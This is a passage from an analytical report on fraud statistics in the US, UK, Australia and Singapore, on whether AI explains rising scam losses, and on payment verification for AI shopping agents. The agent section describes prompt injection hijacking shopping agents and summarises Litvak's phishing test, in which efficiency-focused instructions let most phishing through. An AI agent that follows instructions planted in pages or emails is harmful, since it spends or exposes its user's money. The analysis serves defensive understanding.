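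One more respondent with a loss of $100,000 would therefore have added more than $5 billion to the national estimate, raising it by half. Javelin has surveyed about 115,000 people over 23 editions, an average of 5,000 each time. If the previous survey was about that size, the entire $8.8 billion decline corresponds to about $164,000 in reported losses. Two respondents who had each lost $82,000 could account for it. Chance is less likely to explain the fall in the number of victims, because that estimate is based on several hundred people's answers, but the new questions could have affected it too.

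A survey of this size will often miss the largest losses. If 50,000 Americans each lost $100,000 to investment scams in a year, for a total of $5 billion, a random sample of 5,010 adults would have about a 40% chance of including none of them.

### An estimate smaller than the reports

Javelin's estimate of scam losses is also inconsistent with FTC data. The estimate is supposed to include unreported losses, but its total of $10.7 billion for all scams is lower than the $11.4 billion consumers reported losing to investment and imposter scams alone.

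The two figures aren't exactly comparable, because people who reported to the FTC in 2025 may have lost the money over several years, and some may exaggerate. But even if a third of the FTC's $15.9 billion should not be counted, the two totals would match only if every victim had reported to the FTC. Javelin must be missing a large part of the money lost to scams, most likely a few very large losses.

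The survey's 45% decline is therefore poor evidence about the total. The survey is better at measuring common scams in which people lose a few hundred dollars, and those may well have become less frequent or less costly even if more people lost their retirement savings in the same year. The FTC and the FBI are more likely to hear from victims with large losses, who have a strong reason to report them, than from someone who lost $40 to a fake shop.

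Sando has a different interpretation, that criminals are "increasingly stealing information instead of money". About 30% of scam victims told Javelin that they had given the scammer banking details such as account numbers or PINs. In *The Decrease in Identity Fraud and Scam Losses Might Be an Omen* (Digital Transactions, 2026), Sando describes victims who believe they stopped a scam in time because they sent no money, even though the criminal has their details and could use them later.

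This is plausible, and the increases in account takeover and new-account fraud fit it. But Javelin hasn't shown that the people who gave away their details one year became identity fraud victims the next. Identity fraud losses were flat in 2025, but if Sando is right, they should rise in later editions.

### Suspected fraud at companies

TransUnion's rate counts attempts, while the other measures count money. It includes transactions that a client refused immediately and those it identified as fraudulent later. According to TransUnion's *As AI-Driven Fraud Grows More Sophisticated, Advanced Digital Defense Becomes Essential* (2026), the rate also includes violations of a company's own policies, some of which may not be fraud. The worldwide rate has fallen every year since 2022, from 4.9% to 4.8% in 2023, 4.2% in 2024 and 3.8% in 2025.

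TransUnion suggests that honest transactions may have grown faster than fraudulent ones, which would lower the fraud rate without reducing the number of attacks. This is probably not the full explanation, because TransUnion's other figures imply that total suspected fraud fell by about 17 or 18%. The number of account takeovers rose by 13% while their share of suspected fraud rose by 37%, to 3.14%, which is possible only if the total fell. The figures for other types of fraud imply a fall of the same size.

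A fall in suspected cases could mean that companies were detecting less of the fraud. TransUnion's clients may have set their systems to let more medium-risk transactions through, and criminals with genuine login details are harder to spot. Criminals can also avoid a company's defences by persuading its customers to make the payments themselves. In the United States, suspected fraud fell by 41% in retail but rose by 7% on dating sites, forums and similar services, where strangers can gain people's trust. TransUnion tells readers to treat the rates as "directional indicators" because clients keep adjusting their controls.

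TransUnion's *Fraud in the Age of Continuous Trust* (2026), the public summary of its latest update, covers the first half of 2026 but doesn't include a new overall fraud rate. EconoTimes' *TransUnion Says 81% of Suspected Digital Fraud Involved Existing Customer Interactions* (2026) reports that 81% of suspected fraud worldwide involved dealings with existing customers. In a June survey, 51% of American business leaders said that scams and other authorised fraud had increased over the past year. That is below Experian's 60%, but Experian asked about losses from all fraud.

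One of TransUnion's measures of new-account fraud, the credit available to synthetic identities at American lenders, fell from $2.6 billion at the end of 2025 to $2.4 billion in June 2026. TransUnion warns that criminals may be moving to other industries, which this figure would not cover.

### How many people lose money

Surveys agree more closely on how many people are victims than on how much money they lose. In Experian's survey, 19% of consumers had lost money to online fraud in the past year, compared with 16% in TransUnion's. Javelin's 36 million victims are about 13% of American adults, or slightly fewer if some people were victims of both identity fraud and a scam.

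The rates differ partly because Experian left out people aged 70 and over. That should raise its rate, since TransUnion found that Gen Z, the youngest adults, were the most likely to report a loss, at 38%. The three companies also define fraud differently. A rate between one in eight and one in five is consistent with all three surveys if their online samples are reasonably representative.

A single year's rate can't show whether fraud is rising, and the comparisons over time show declines. Javelin's count of victims fell by 4 million in 2025. In TransUnion's international survey, the share of consumers who had lost money fell from 29% to 26%. Total losses can rise even as the number of victims falls if the largest losses are growing.

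TransUnion's survey puts Americans' losses to digital fraud at $99 billion, more than two and a half times the estimate from Javelin's survey. TransUnion multiplied the number of adults by the 16% who had lost money, and then by the median loss of $2,307. But calculating a total requires the average loss, and the median is the middle value. If three victims lose $100, $200 and $9,700, their losses total $10,000, but multiplying the median by three gives $600. A few large losses usually pull the average well above the median, so TransUnion's method would normally produce too low a total. Yet its median is more than twice Javelin's average loss of about $1,050 per victim. The two surveys must have counted different kinds of losses, reached different people or treated unusual answers differently.

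### Britain's bank records

Britain has better data because banks there record payment fraud and report it to their trade body. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) counts only cases in which money was lost and separates unauthorised fraud from bank transfer scams. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) gives the losses for the first half of 2026, and BriefTea's *UK fraud losses reach £659.5m in six months, up 8%* gives the number of cases.

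| UK payment fraud | 2024 | 2025 | Change | First half of 2026 | Change from first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised losses | £744.2m | £703.4m | −5% | £343.5m | −2% |
| Bank transfer scam losses | £484.0m | £576.4m | +19% | £316m | +22% |
| Total losses | £1,228.2m | £1,279.8m | +4% | £659.5m | +8% |
| Total cases | 3.68m | 4.06m | +11% | 1.78m | −14% |

Scams account for all of the increase in losses. The pattern is probably the same in the United States, where reported scam losses rose while Javelin's estimate for identity fraud stayed flat. In Britain, losses to investment, romance, purchase and advance-fee scams all reached records in 2025, and together they grew by 35%. Losses to criminals posing as bank staff or police fell to £55.5 million, the lowest since 2020. UK Finance attributes the fall to checks that warn customers when the name on an account doesn't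 match the person they mean to pay. These checks are less useful against investment scams, because the victim already believes the criminal is the right person to pay.

The record for investment scams may overstate how much of this fraud happened in 2025. Banks log a scam when they confirm it, which can be years after the first payment. Since 2024, British banks have also had to refund many victims of transfer scams, so victims have more reason to report them.

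Unauthorised fraud in 2025 followed the pattern in Javelin's data, with more cases and a smaller average loss. Most of the cases were online purchases with stolen card details, and the average loss was £132. UK Finance counts cards and accounts, so a person with two stolen cards appears twice. The pattern did not continue in early 2026, when unauthorised cases fell by 17% but losses barely changed, so the average loss rose by almost a fifth.

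British fraud losses have changed little since 2020. Before adjusting for inflation, the 2025 total was 6% higher than in 2020 but below the £1,313.6 million of 2021. In 2025, card fraud fell from 0.060% to 0.057% of card spending, about a third lower than in 2016.

Even bank records are revised after publication. Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* covered the first results for 2024, and UK Finance has since raised the total from £1.17 billion to £1.228 billion. The official 4% rise in losses in 2025 would be 9% if measured against the original figure. Which? also reported that the number of bank transfer scams fell by 20% in 2024, but in the revised data it fell by less than 1%.

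The latest half-year growth rate, 8%, has the opposite problem. UK Finance's *Half Year Fraud Report 2025* (2025) originally put losses for the first half of 2025 at £629.3 million, which would make the 2026 increase about 5%. The 8% rate implies that UK Finance has since lowered the 2025 figure to about £611 million.

UK Finance recorded fewer fraud cases in the first half of 2026, but a second British source, the non-profit Cifas, recorded more. Cifas runs a national database in which organisations file the frauds they encounter. *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* (Muncaster, 2026) reports more than 220,000 filings in those six months, a record for the first half of a year. Filings for identity fraud rose by 9% and for account takeover by 5%. Filings about money mules, people who let criminals move stolen money through their accounts, rose by 69%, partly because of better detection and a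 new filing category that Cifas introduced in 2025. Filings for false identities fell by 35%.

### Australia's fall and partial recovery

Australians reported scam losses of A$2.18 billion in 2025, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Targeting scams* (2026). That was 7.8% more than in 2024 and about 21% more than in 2021, when losses were A$1.8 billion, but 29.7% less than the 2022 peak of A$3.1 billion. Whether losses have risen or fallen therefore depends on the starting year.

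Total scam reports in Australia fell by 2.7% in 2025, but reports that involved a loss rose by 11.2%. In data from Scamwatch, the government's reporting service, the median loss dropped from A$500 to A$400. Losses to investment scams fell by 11.4%, whereas in Britain they reached a record.

The Centre combines data from five organisations and tries to remove duplicates. In 2025 this reduced the total by A$438 million, or about 17%, which suggests how much adding the FTC's and FBI's figures together could overstate losses. The Centre urges caution about the data from banks, its largest source, because the exchange that supplies it stopped identifying which banks' reports it included. Losses in the banks' data grew by 3.7%. The fastest growth, 44.5%, was in reports to the financial regulator, which had simplified its online form and received many complaints about a single case with overseas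 victims.

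## Does AI adoption explain the change in fraud?

Criminals' adoption of AI probably explains part of the recent rise in scam losses. In the United States, the losses that victims connected with AI equal about a fifth of the increase, so AI could explain all of it only if victims didn't recognize its role in most of the cases where it was used. Nobody has published data showing that AI adoption by consumers or businesses leads to higher losses.

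### Criminals: the FBI's first count

IC3, the FBI's complaint centre, counted AI-related complaints for the first time in 2025. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million. They accounted for 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all losses.

Total losses rose by about $4.3 billion, from $16.6 billion in 2024 to $20.9 billion in 2025. If there were no AI-related losses in 2024, and none of those in 2025 would have happened without AI, the recorded AI-related losses would explain 21% of the increase. Actual AI-related losses would have to be 4.8 times the recorded amount to explain all of it.

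Both assumptions are too generous. Criminals were already using AI in 2024, and some victims of AI-enabled fraud would have fallen for a message written by a person. Let *s* be the share of AI-related losses that is new since 2024 and would not have occurred without AI, and let *u* be the true AI-related losses divided by the recorded ones. AI explains the whole increase only if

*s* × *u* × $0.893 billion = $4.28 billion.

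| Share of AI-related losses that is new and due to AI (*s*) | Undercount needed (*u*) | AI-related share of all losses |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.8 times | 20% |
| 50% | 9.6 times | 41% |
| 25% | 19 times | 82% |

A fivefold undercount is quite possible, because victims often cannot tell that a criminal used AI, and the scam insiders in Gressel and colleagues' later interviews used ChatGPT in their daily work. Americans lost $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment scams in 2025, according to the FBI, which attributes these scams largely to criminal groups in Southeast Asia, where those insiders worked. If all of these scams involved a chatbot at some point, AI would have played some part in at least a third of all reported losses.

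Losses to these scams grew by 25%, or about $1.4 billion. Even if AI caused all of that growth, it would explain only a third of the total increase in losses, unless losses would have fallen without it.

The FBI's own argument for an undercount is weaker. Victims connected AI with $632 million of the more than $8 billion lost to investment scams, and the FBI concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. But the gap would also exist if AI had no part in most of these scams.

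The count can also be too high. IC3 applies the label to any complaint that mentions AI, so a person who lost money in a fake "AI trading" scheme would presumably be counted even if the criminals used no AI. The total also includes complaints that aren't about fraud, such as 763 about harassment or stalking.

### Which schemes grew

Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses. Business email compromise, which includes the widely reported calls from deepfake executives, accounts for about $30 million across 135 complaints. The table shows the FBI's AI figures alongside growth rates from *The Scam Economy* (2026), a report by the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group.

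| Scheme | AI-related losses in 2025 | Share of the scheme's losses | Growth in all losses to the scheme since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632 million | 7.3% | 32% |
| Romance and confidence | $19 million | 2.0% | 38% |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | 1.0% | 10% |
| Tech support | $19 million | 0.9% | 46% |
| Government impersonation | $7 million | 0.9% | 97% |

Losses to government impersonation almost doubled, although less than 1% of them were reported with any mention of AI. If AI were driving the increase, the schemes that used it most would probably have grown fastest. This is only weak evidence against an AI effect, because victims may notice AI more easily in a celebrity's investment video than in a call from a supposed tax officer.

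### The $6.3 billion estimate

The Consumer Federation of America estimates that AI-enabled crime caused $6.3 billion in losses. It multiplied the FBI's figure of $893 million by 7.1 because a 2017 government survey found that only about 14% of financial fraud victims reported to law enforcement. It also multiplied total losses by 7.1, which gave $148.2 billion, so AI's share remains 4.3%.

The multiplier corrects for unreported crimes but not for victims who reported a crime without knowing that AI was involved, which is the undercount that matters here. The 14% is a share of victims, not of dollars, so if people with large losses report more often, as seems likely, 7.1 is too high a multiplier for dollar losses. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) wrote in its press release that AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion", but the $148.2 billion already includes that sum.

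In Britain, the City of London Police recorded 956 reports in 2025–26 in which victims identified AI as a factor, up from 193 the year before. Losses in these reports rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. That increase of £8.4 million is about a tenth of the £92 million rise in bank transfer scam losses in 2025, although the two figures cover different periods and different kinds of fraud. Some of the growth in reports must come from victims who have learned to suspect AI.

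### Consumers: income and age

Experian's breakdown by income is the closest its report comes to testing whether consumers who adopt AI suffer more fraud. The first three rows of this table show accounts opened in the past six months, and the others show frauds encountered in the past year.

| | Under $50,000 | $50,000–$99,999 | $100,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened an AI chatbot account | 18% | 18% | 39% |
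| Opened an account with an online marketplace | 16% | 26% | 35% |
| Sum of the shares for all ten kinds of account | 180% | 230% | 310% |
| Package delivery scams | 12% | 13% | 23% |
| Fake customer support | 13% | 10% | 20% |
| Stolen card information | 12% | 15% | 21% |
| Phishing | 27% | 24% | 27% |

High-income consumers open more than twice as many chatbot accounts as low-income consumers and encounter nearly twice as many delivery scams. They also open more accounts of almost every other kind. Someone who orders a parcel every week is more likely to believe a text about a missed delivery, whether or not they use a chatbot. Phishing, which reaches anyone with a phone, is equally common in both groups.

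General online activity does not fit the pattern of fraud perfectly either. Middle-income consumers opened more accounts than low-income consumers but reported about the same amount of fraud. The two groups opened chatbot accounts equally often, so chatbot accounts fit slightly better here. But with only three income groups, anything that rises mainly above an income of $100,000 would fit just as well, such as the number of credit cards a person carries.

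Comparing age groups is a better test, and it counts against consumer adoption as the main cause. The Consumer Federation of America's comparison of FBI data shows that reported losses grew faster in each older group of adults. They rose by 4% among people in their twenties, 24% in their thirties, 34% in their forties, 47% in their fifties and about 60% among those aged 60 or over. The oldest group accounts for roughly $2.9 billion of the $4.3 billion increase, yet Gottfried and colleagues found that most people aged 65 or over never use chatbots.

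The one exception to the pattern is people under 20, whose losses almost tripled, but only to $67 million. Some complainants also give no age. The older people who lost money could be the minority who use AI, and only data on individuals could rule that out.

Experian has data on people's AI use and their losses but has not published a table comparing the two. About 620 of its 2,000 respondents had used AI tools to shop or book. If their loss rate differed from everyone else's by four percentage points or more, a simple comparison would probably show it. Experian would then need to compare people of similar age and income who shop online about equally often.

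### Businesses: attacks and adoption

Among the seven sectors in Experian's charts, fintechs use AI against fraud most widely, and no fintech said it was unaffected by AI-enabled fraud. Sectors where more companies use no AI also have more companies that say they are unaffected, and the correlation between the two percentages is 0.96, close to the maximum of 1.

This evidence is much weaker under a different measure of adoption. The share of companies with generative AI in production has a correlation of only 0.05 with the share seeing no AI-enabled fraud. Fintechs have the lowest share in production, at 32%, and digital-only retailers have the highest, at 43%, although 13% of those retailers see no impact from AI-enabled fraud.

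The first correlation also depends on a few companies. Among retailers with both shops and websites, about three use no AI and about five see no impact. The fintech percentages are consistent with a sample of 37 companies, and in a sample that small, the true rate could be as high as 8% when the result is zero.

Even if the pattern is real, it may exist because companies under attack buy more AI, or because companies with AI detect more fraud. Experian gives no losses by sector, so its data can't show whether companies that adopted AI went on to lose more money. Tests at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions suggest the opposite, since its machine learning model was better at finding fraud than random checks were.

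### Singapore: high AI use and falling fraud

If widespread public use of AI inevitably raised fraud, fraud should be growing in Singapore. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 63.4% of Singapore's working-age population used generative AI in early 2026, up from 60.9% in late 2025. That was the second-highest rate in the world and twice the American rate of 31.3%. Microsoft bases these estimates on data from its own products, adjusted for differences in devices and internet access.

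Yet scams in Singapore declined. The Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* reports that cases fell by 27.6% to 37,308 in 2025, and losses by 17.9% to S$913.1 million. The force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* reports that in the first half of 2026, cases fell by another 14.4% from a year earlier, and losses again fell by 17.9%.

The fall in cases is more reliable than the fall in losses. Four cases accounted for S$237.9 million of the 2024 losses, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Five Things You Should Know about the Annual Scams and Cybercrime Brief* (2025). Without them, losses would have risen by about 4% in 2025, although a fair comparison would also leave out the largest cases of that year. The police also revise their figures upwards. Their first count for the first half of 2025 was S$456 million, according to The Star's *Scam victims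 in Singapore lost S$456mil in first half of 2025* (2025), and it has since grown to S$500.2 million. If the 2026 figure grows by the same proportion, the latest fall will be about 10%.

Singapore introduced many countermeasures during these years, but most came too late to explain the start of the decline. Cases had fallen by 26% in the first half of 2025. The government then let police restrict the bank accounts of victims who refuse to believe they are being deceived (July 2025), limited banking and phone services for people who help scammers (October) and introduced caning for scammers (December).

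One earlier measure does fit the timing. In June 2024 the government issued codes of practice requiring Meta, Telegram, WeChat and the marketplace Carousell to act against scams. Cases involving these services fell by 36.5% in 2025. On TikTok, which the codes did not cover, they rose by 37.8%, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Scams and Cybercrime Fell by Almost a Quarter in 2025* (2026). Some scammers may have moved to TikTok, but total cases would not have fallen so far if all of them had. The pattern was less clear in early 2026, when cases fell on TikTok but rose by 17% on Carousell, partly because of fake sales of Pokémon cards.

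AI was also used against fraud. Singapore's government technology agency used machine learning to find suspicious activity on Singpass, the national digital identity. The agency's improved anti-fraud system led to the closure of more than 4,600 fraudulently created financial accounts in 2025.

Criminals use AI against Singaporeans too. Tabla, a local newspaper, reports that in a case involving deepfakes, one victim lost S$4.9 million after he thought he was speaking to government officials. Scams by criminals posing as officials more than doubled in 2025, even as the total fell. In the first half of 2026, losses from business email compromise nearly tripled to S$57.3 million, and the police mention "digital manipulation" among the methods.

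A single country where cases fell despite high consumer adoption disproves the claim that high adoption always brings rising fraud, but it doesn't show that AI has no effect, because cases might have fallen further without it. It is also weak evidence about adoption by criminals, many of whom work abroad and use the same AI tools against every country. On Microsoft's measure, Britain (42.2%) and Australia (39.5%) also have higher AI use than the United States. Reported scam losses rose in all three in 2025, so there is no simple relationship between the level of AI use and the change in fraud.

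### Other causes

Fraud was growing rapidly before generative AI became popular. Losses reported to IC3 rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, or about 57% a year. After OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, losses grew by about 27% a year to 2025. The pandemic may have made the earlier growth unusually fast by pushing much of daily life online. Still, anyone who attributes the recent growth to AI has to explain why it was slower than before.

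Cryptocurrency appears in far more complaints than AI does. Losses involving cryptocurrency grew by about $2 billion to $11.4 billion in 2025, more than half of the total. Victims can use it to send large sums abroad, and no bank can reverse the payment. The two causes overlap, because 74% of AI-related losses also involved cryptocurrency. A scammer may use a chatbot to win the victim's trust and a digital wallet to collect the money, so it makes little sense to divide the loss between AI and cryptocurrency.

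Part of the increase may also come from more victims reporting their losses, as with the FTC's figures. Complaints to IC3 rose 17% in 2025, while the average loss rose only about 7%.

Fraud also grows when people make more payments online. Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor June edition 2026* (2026) covers British payments that customers make directly from their bank accounts through another company's service. Banks told the organisation that fraud was growing broadly in line with these payments and becoming more sophisticated "rather than changing fundamentally". This evidence is anecdotal, but it comes from firms that see the cases. If payments and fraud both double, the risk per payment is unchanged, and AI isn't needed to explain the increase.

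### The case for an AI effect

UK Finance believes AI is already raising fraud losses. It says AI has created a "lower barrier for entry" for criminals, according to City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* (2026). In FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms*, UK Finance's head of economic crime, Ruth Ray, says AI makes investment fraud easier because criminals can write more sophisticated messages and quickly build websites that make a business look legitimate.

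The British figures partly fit this account. Investment fraud cases rose by 26% in 2025 to 14,893 and romance fraud losses rose by 23%, while losses to unauthorised fraud fell. Investment and romance fraud both depend on persuasion, for which a chatbot is most useful. The experiments on phishing and romance-baiting also showed that AI can persuade people at low cost. Together with the interviews of scam insiders, this evidence makes it likely that AI helps criminals take more money than they otherwise would.

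Losses to criminals posing as bank staff or police fell, although fluent scripts and cloned voices should help with those scams. Checks on the payee's name may have outweighed any help AI gave the criminals. UK Finance has an interest in where people place the blame, since its members refund many victims. In its annual report, it urges Ofcom, the communications regulator, to impose its strongest duties on the largest online platforms. Two-thirds of bank transfer scams do begin online, but criminals could reach victims there long before generative AI.

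### A study that could settle it

The effect of consumer adoption would be the easiest to test. A bank could offer a free AI shopping assistant to a random half of its willing customers, then use its own records to compare the two halves' fraud losses a year later. Random selection would mean that the groups differed only by chance in age, wealth and online habits.

The study would have to be large. Suppose 15% of customers normally lose money in a year and AI use raises this to 17%. If everyone in one group used the assistant and nobody in the other did, the bank would need about 5,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In practice, many people would ignore the offer, and some in the other group would use AI anyway. If the offer raised AI use by only 30 percentage points, the expected difference would shrink from 2 points to 0.6, and each group would need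 about 56,000 people, which is feasible for a large bank.

Companies could test the effect of their own adoption in a similar way, by introducing an AI tool for randomly chosen accounts first. They would have to compare the money lost, not the number of frauds detected.

Nobody can randomly assign AI to criminals, but police could study its effect using phones and computers seized from a scam operation. Investigators could check which conversations used a chatbot, rather than relying on victims to recognise it, and compare how much money each worker took before and after the operation adopted chatbots. However, the operation may have changed its methods in other ways at the same time, and operations that police manage to raid may not be typical.

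A second test would compare the percentage change in scams in different languages before and after a new AI model's release. Microsoft reports that OpenAI's models went from about 50% to 80% on a standard knowledge test in Japanese between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, while the gap with English shrank from 20 points to 9. If AI helps foreign criminals write to victims, scams in Japanese should have grown faster after such improvements than scams in English, where the models were already fluent. Microsoft also reports that better Japanese led more Japanese people to use AI, so researchers would need to look separately at victims who had never used it. If scams against those people also rose, their own adoption of AI could not be the reason.

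## What changes when AI agents buy for people, and who pays when it goes wrong?

In Experian's survey, 31% of consumers had used AI tools to help with online purchases or bookings, and 23% would consider it. Another 31% rejected the idea, with 15% unwilling to consider it and 16% strongly opposed. The rest were unsure.

Experian's 31% combines consumers who took advice from AI and then paid on a shop's website with any who let an AI agent pay. Most had probably only taken advice, since under 5% of adults in the March Ipsos poll had ever used an AI system that completed tasks by itself. Taking advice still carries some risk, because a criminal can try to get a fake shop into the AI's answer.

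Only 21% of consumers were comfortable relying on AI to complete travel purchases, and 17% for financial decisions. Experian writes that comfort is strongest for routine or cheap purchases but publishes no figure for those, so readers can't tell how far comfort drops when more money is at stake.

The 17% also seems at odds with Experian's *More than Half of Consumers are Comfortable with AI Agents* (2026), a September release about agents applying for credit. The wording may explain the difference, because a person can choose a loan herself and have an agent fill in the form, while relying on AI for the decision means giving up the choice.

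### Agents that can pay

Experian ran its survey in April, before the best-known shopping agents could pay. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced on 13 November that Dots, the company's personal agents, could pay by card on behalf of American subscribers to its Pro plan. On 2 December, OpenAI extended Dots to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that American Plus subscribers can use the wallet too.

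Meta's agent, Muse, can also shop. *Introducing Muse* (Meta, 2026) describes payments with a single-use card number, so the shop never sees the real one. Shopping was the most common use of Muse, and purchases averaged more than $200, according to Meta figures cited in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026). A few expensive orders can raise an average, and early users are more adventurous than most people, but some are clearly trusting Muse with more than small household purchases.

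OpenAI's Dots agents cannot yet spend unsupervised. The user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves the payment with a face or fingerprint scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). OpenAI expects users to delegate more later, within limits on spending, category or time, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026).

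Wagman (2026) argues in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that requiring people to approve every purchase won't last and shouldn't, because an agent that always needs permission is only a faster checkout button. Nawrocki (2026) reports in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that Google's payment protocol now supports purchases with no human present, such as buying concert tickets the moment they go on sale.

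### One purchase, five checks

Experian (2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks her agent for the best noise-cancelling headphones. With a wallet like OpenAI's, the purchase might go as follows.

1. She sets a limit of $300. The agent compares products and picks a $280 pair from a shop she has never used.
2. The wallet shows her the item and the total, and she approves them with her fingerprint.
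3. The wallet sends the shop a token, a substitute number that stands in for her card details.
4. The shop and her bank decide whether to accept the order.

Experian lists five things that a business may need to verify before it accepts.

| What to verify | Question about the headphones | What could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person | Is she a real customer who owns this card? | A thief has set up an agent with her stolen card |
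| The agent | Is this software really the agent named in the request? | A criminal's bot is using the name of a well-known agent |
| The tie between them | Does this agent work for this customer? | A genuine agent is paying with a stranger's card |
| The permissions | May the agent spend $280 at this shop? | She set a limit of $200 or approved a different pair |
| The context | Does the request make sense? | The order is for ten pairs, sent to a new address |

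Websites can't answer these questions with ordinary bot detection, which is designed to distinguish people from software. A filter that caught every bot would reject the traveller's order. OpenAI therefore tells websites to avoid blocking agents by accident, but Steele notes that some retailers have banned agents altogether.

Bot detection can also fail in the opposite way. Loosemore (2026) explains in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for managers, that some agents sign their traffic digitally, while others work inside the customer's own browser or app. The second kind may look to the shop like an ordinary logged-in customer. Behavioural biometrics have a similar problem, because the agent does the typing.

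The traffic figures that companies quote about AI agents are weak evidence of how much agents buy. Experian's *Trust is the foundation of agentic commerce*, the page for its Agent Trust product, cites data showing that bots make 57.5% of requests for web pages and that visits to American retail sites driven by generative AI grew 693% in a year. Neither figure measures purchases. Bots include search engine crawlers, and a visit may count as AI-driven when a person follows a link from a chatbot.

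### Fake agents, hijacked agents and excessive permissions

A criminal can impersonate a popular AI agent by giving a bot the same name, which works if the shop relies on the name alone. A digital signature prevents this because the criminal can't copy the secret key that produces the signature.

Signatures don't help when a criminal hijacks a genuine agent. One method is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Lies that deceive people can also work on agents.

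Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, tested this second weakness in AI agents that handle email. He gave 11 models 2,000 synthetic emails, half of them phishing, under ten sets of standing instructions. The models made 220,000 decisions about whether to follow a link or block it. One model, GPT-4o-mini, let through under 1% of the phishing emails when its instructions put security first, but 97% when they emphasised efficiency. A company could therefore make its agent much easier to deceive by telling it to be quick and helpful.

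The most effective instructions were to compare the sender's web domain with the domain in the link. Models given these instructions caught up to 93.7% of the phishing emails and blocked only 3.8% of the legitimate ones. But detection fell by as much as half when the criminal registered a single domain and used it for both. The models had usually applied the rule correctly, but the matching domains satisfied it.

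Birch expects agents to be much less likely than people to overlook a misspelt web address. If he is right, consumers who use agents could avoid some fraud. Litvak's results suggest that the benefit would be smaller against criminals who know which detail the agent checks.

The experiment is a poor guide to how often today's shopping agents would pay a fake shop. It used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and involved no purchases. The sender's domain matched the link in 98.4% of the legitimate emails, which made the task easier than sorting a real inbox. Litvak found many more false alarms when genuine senders linked to other companies' sites.

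The damage from a hijacked agent depends on its permissions. An agent given a shopping task could get more access to a bank account than the purchase requires, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026). Meta plans to let Muse use logins saved in people's password managers. If a criminal hijacked an agent with such access, the losses could go well beyond one card.

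Even a spending limit can offer less protection than it seems to. Suppose an agent may spend $200 per purchase without approval, makes up to five purchases a day, and its owner checks her card statement every 30 days. A hijacker could spend

$200 × 5 × 30 = $30,000

before she noticed. A monthly cap of $500 would reduce that to $500, but someone has to keep a running total across every shop. Each shop sees only its own order, which is within the $200 limit.

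In its January forecast, Experian put "machine-to-machine mayhem" first among five threats for 2026. It predicted that fraud was inevitable with so many companies rushing into AI agents, and that this fraud would reach a "tipping point" and force decisions about liability. The debate about liability has started, but no one can check whether agent fraud has reached a tipping point, because Experian gave no number and the main fraud statistics have no category for agents. Card payments also lack a common marker to show that an agent took part. EMVCo (2026), which maintains technical standards for cards, says only that it may add one later.

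### How Know Your Agent works

Know Your Agent (KYA) extends the identity checks that banks make on new customers to the software acting on customers' behalf. Experian launched its version, Agent Trust, on 30 April. For the headphones, it would work roughly like this.

1. Experian verifies the traveller's identity and her payment method.
2. It creates a lasting link between her, her device and her agent, which it calls Human-to-Agent Binding.
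3. When the agent tries to buy, the shop receives a token that combines her identity, her consent and an estimate of the fraud risk.
4. The shop approves, questions or blocks the order. Experian also keeps a registry in which each agent has a trust score that changes with its behaviour.

Rijo (2026), in *Experian's checks on AI shopping agents gain DataDome behavior monitoring*, points out that an agent tied to a real person can still be hijacked in the middle of a purchase. To address this, Experian announced a partnership on 1 October with DataDome, a security company that monitors what the agent does throughout its visit. DataDome says it can assess each session in under two milliseconds. The announcement included no price, launch date or first customer, and no evidence of how many hijacked agents the system catches.

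Experian overstates what its checks can do when it promises that an agent "cannot act beyond the scope of human approval". A shop can compare the price and the merchant with what the traveller authorised, but it can't tell whether these were the headphones she wanted. Wagman makes the same point about signed records of consent, which prove what a user approved but not that the agent understood it.

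Another gap is agents that arrive without a token. Loosemore therefore recommends safeguards on the purchase itself, such as a spending cap, a fresh request for confirmation, a receipt and a way to undo the purchase. These protect the customer even if the shop never knows an agent was involved.

The payment networks and technology companies have their own schemes.

| Scheme | Backers | Purpose | State in late 2026 |
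|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa | Helps shops tell verified agents from other bots | Launched; Visa announced live agent purchases in Europe in July |
| Agent Pay | Mastercard | Allows payments only from registered agents | Enabled for all Mastercard issuers in Europe |
| Verifiable Intent | Mastercard, with Google | Links an agent's action to the customer's consent | Announced in March; now a basis for wider standards |
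| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Google, which has given it to the FIDO Alliance | Records what a user requested and approved, with a digital signature | New version in April; wider standards in development |
| KYAPay | Skyfire, with Experian and Akamai | Gives agents a standard way to identify themselves and their users | Open to developers and businesses |
| EMV agentic payments framework | EMVCo | Shares a customer's instructions among the companies involved | Draft; public comments closed on 30 September |

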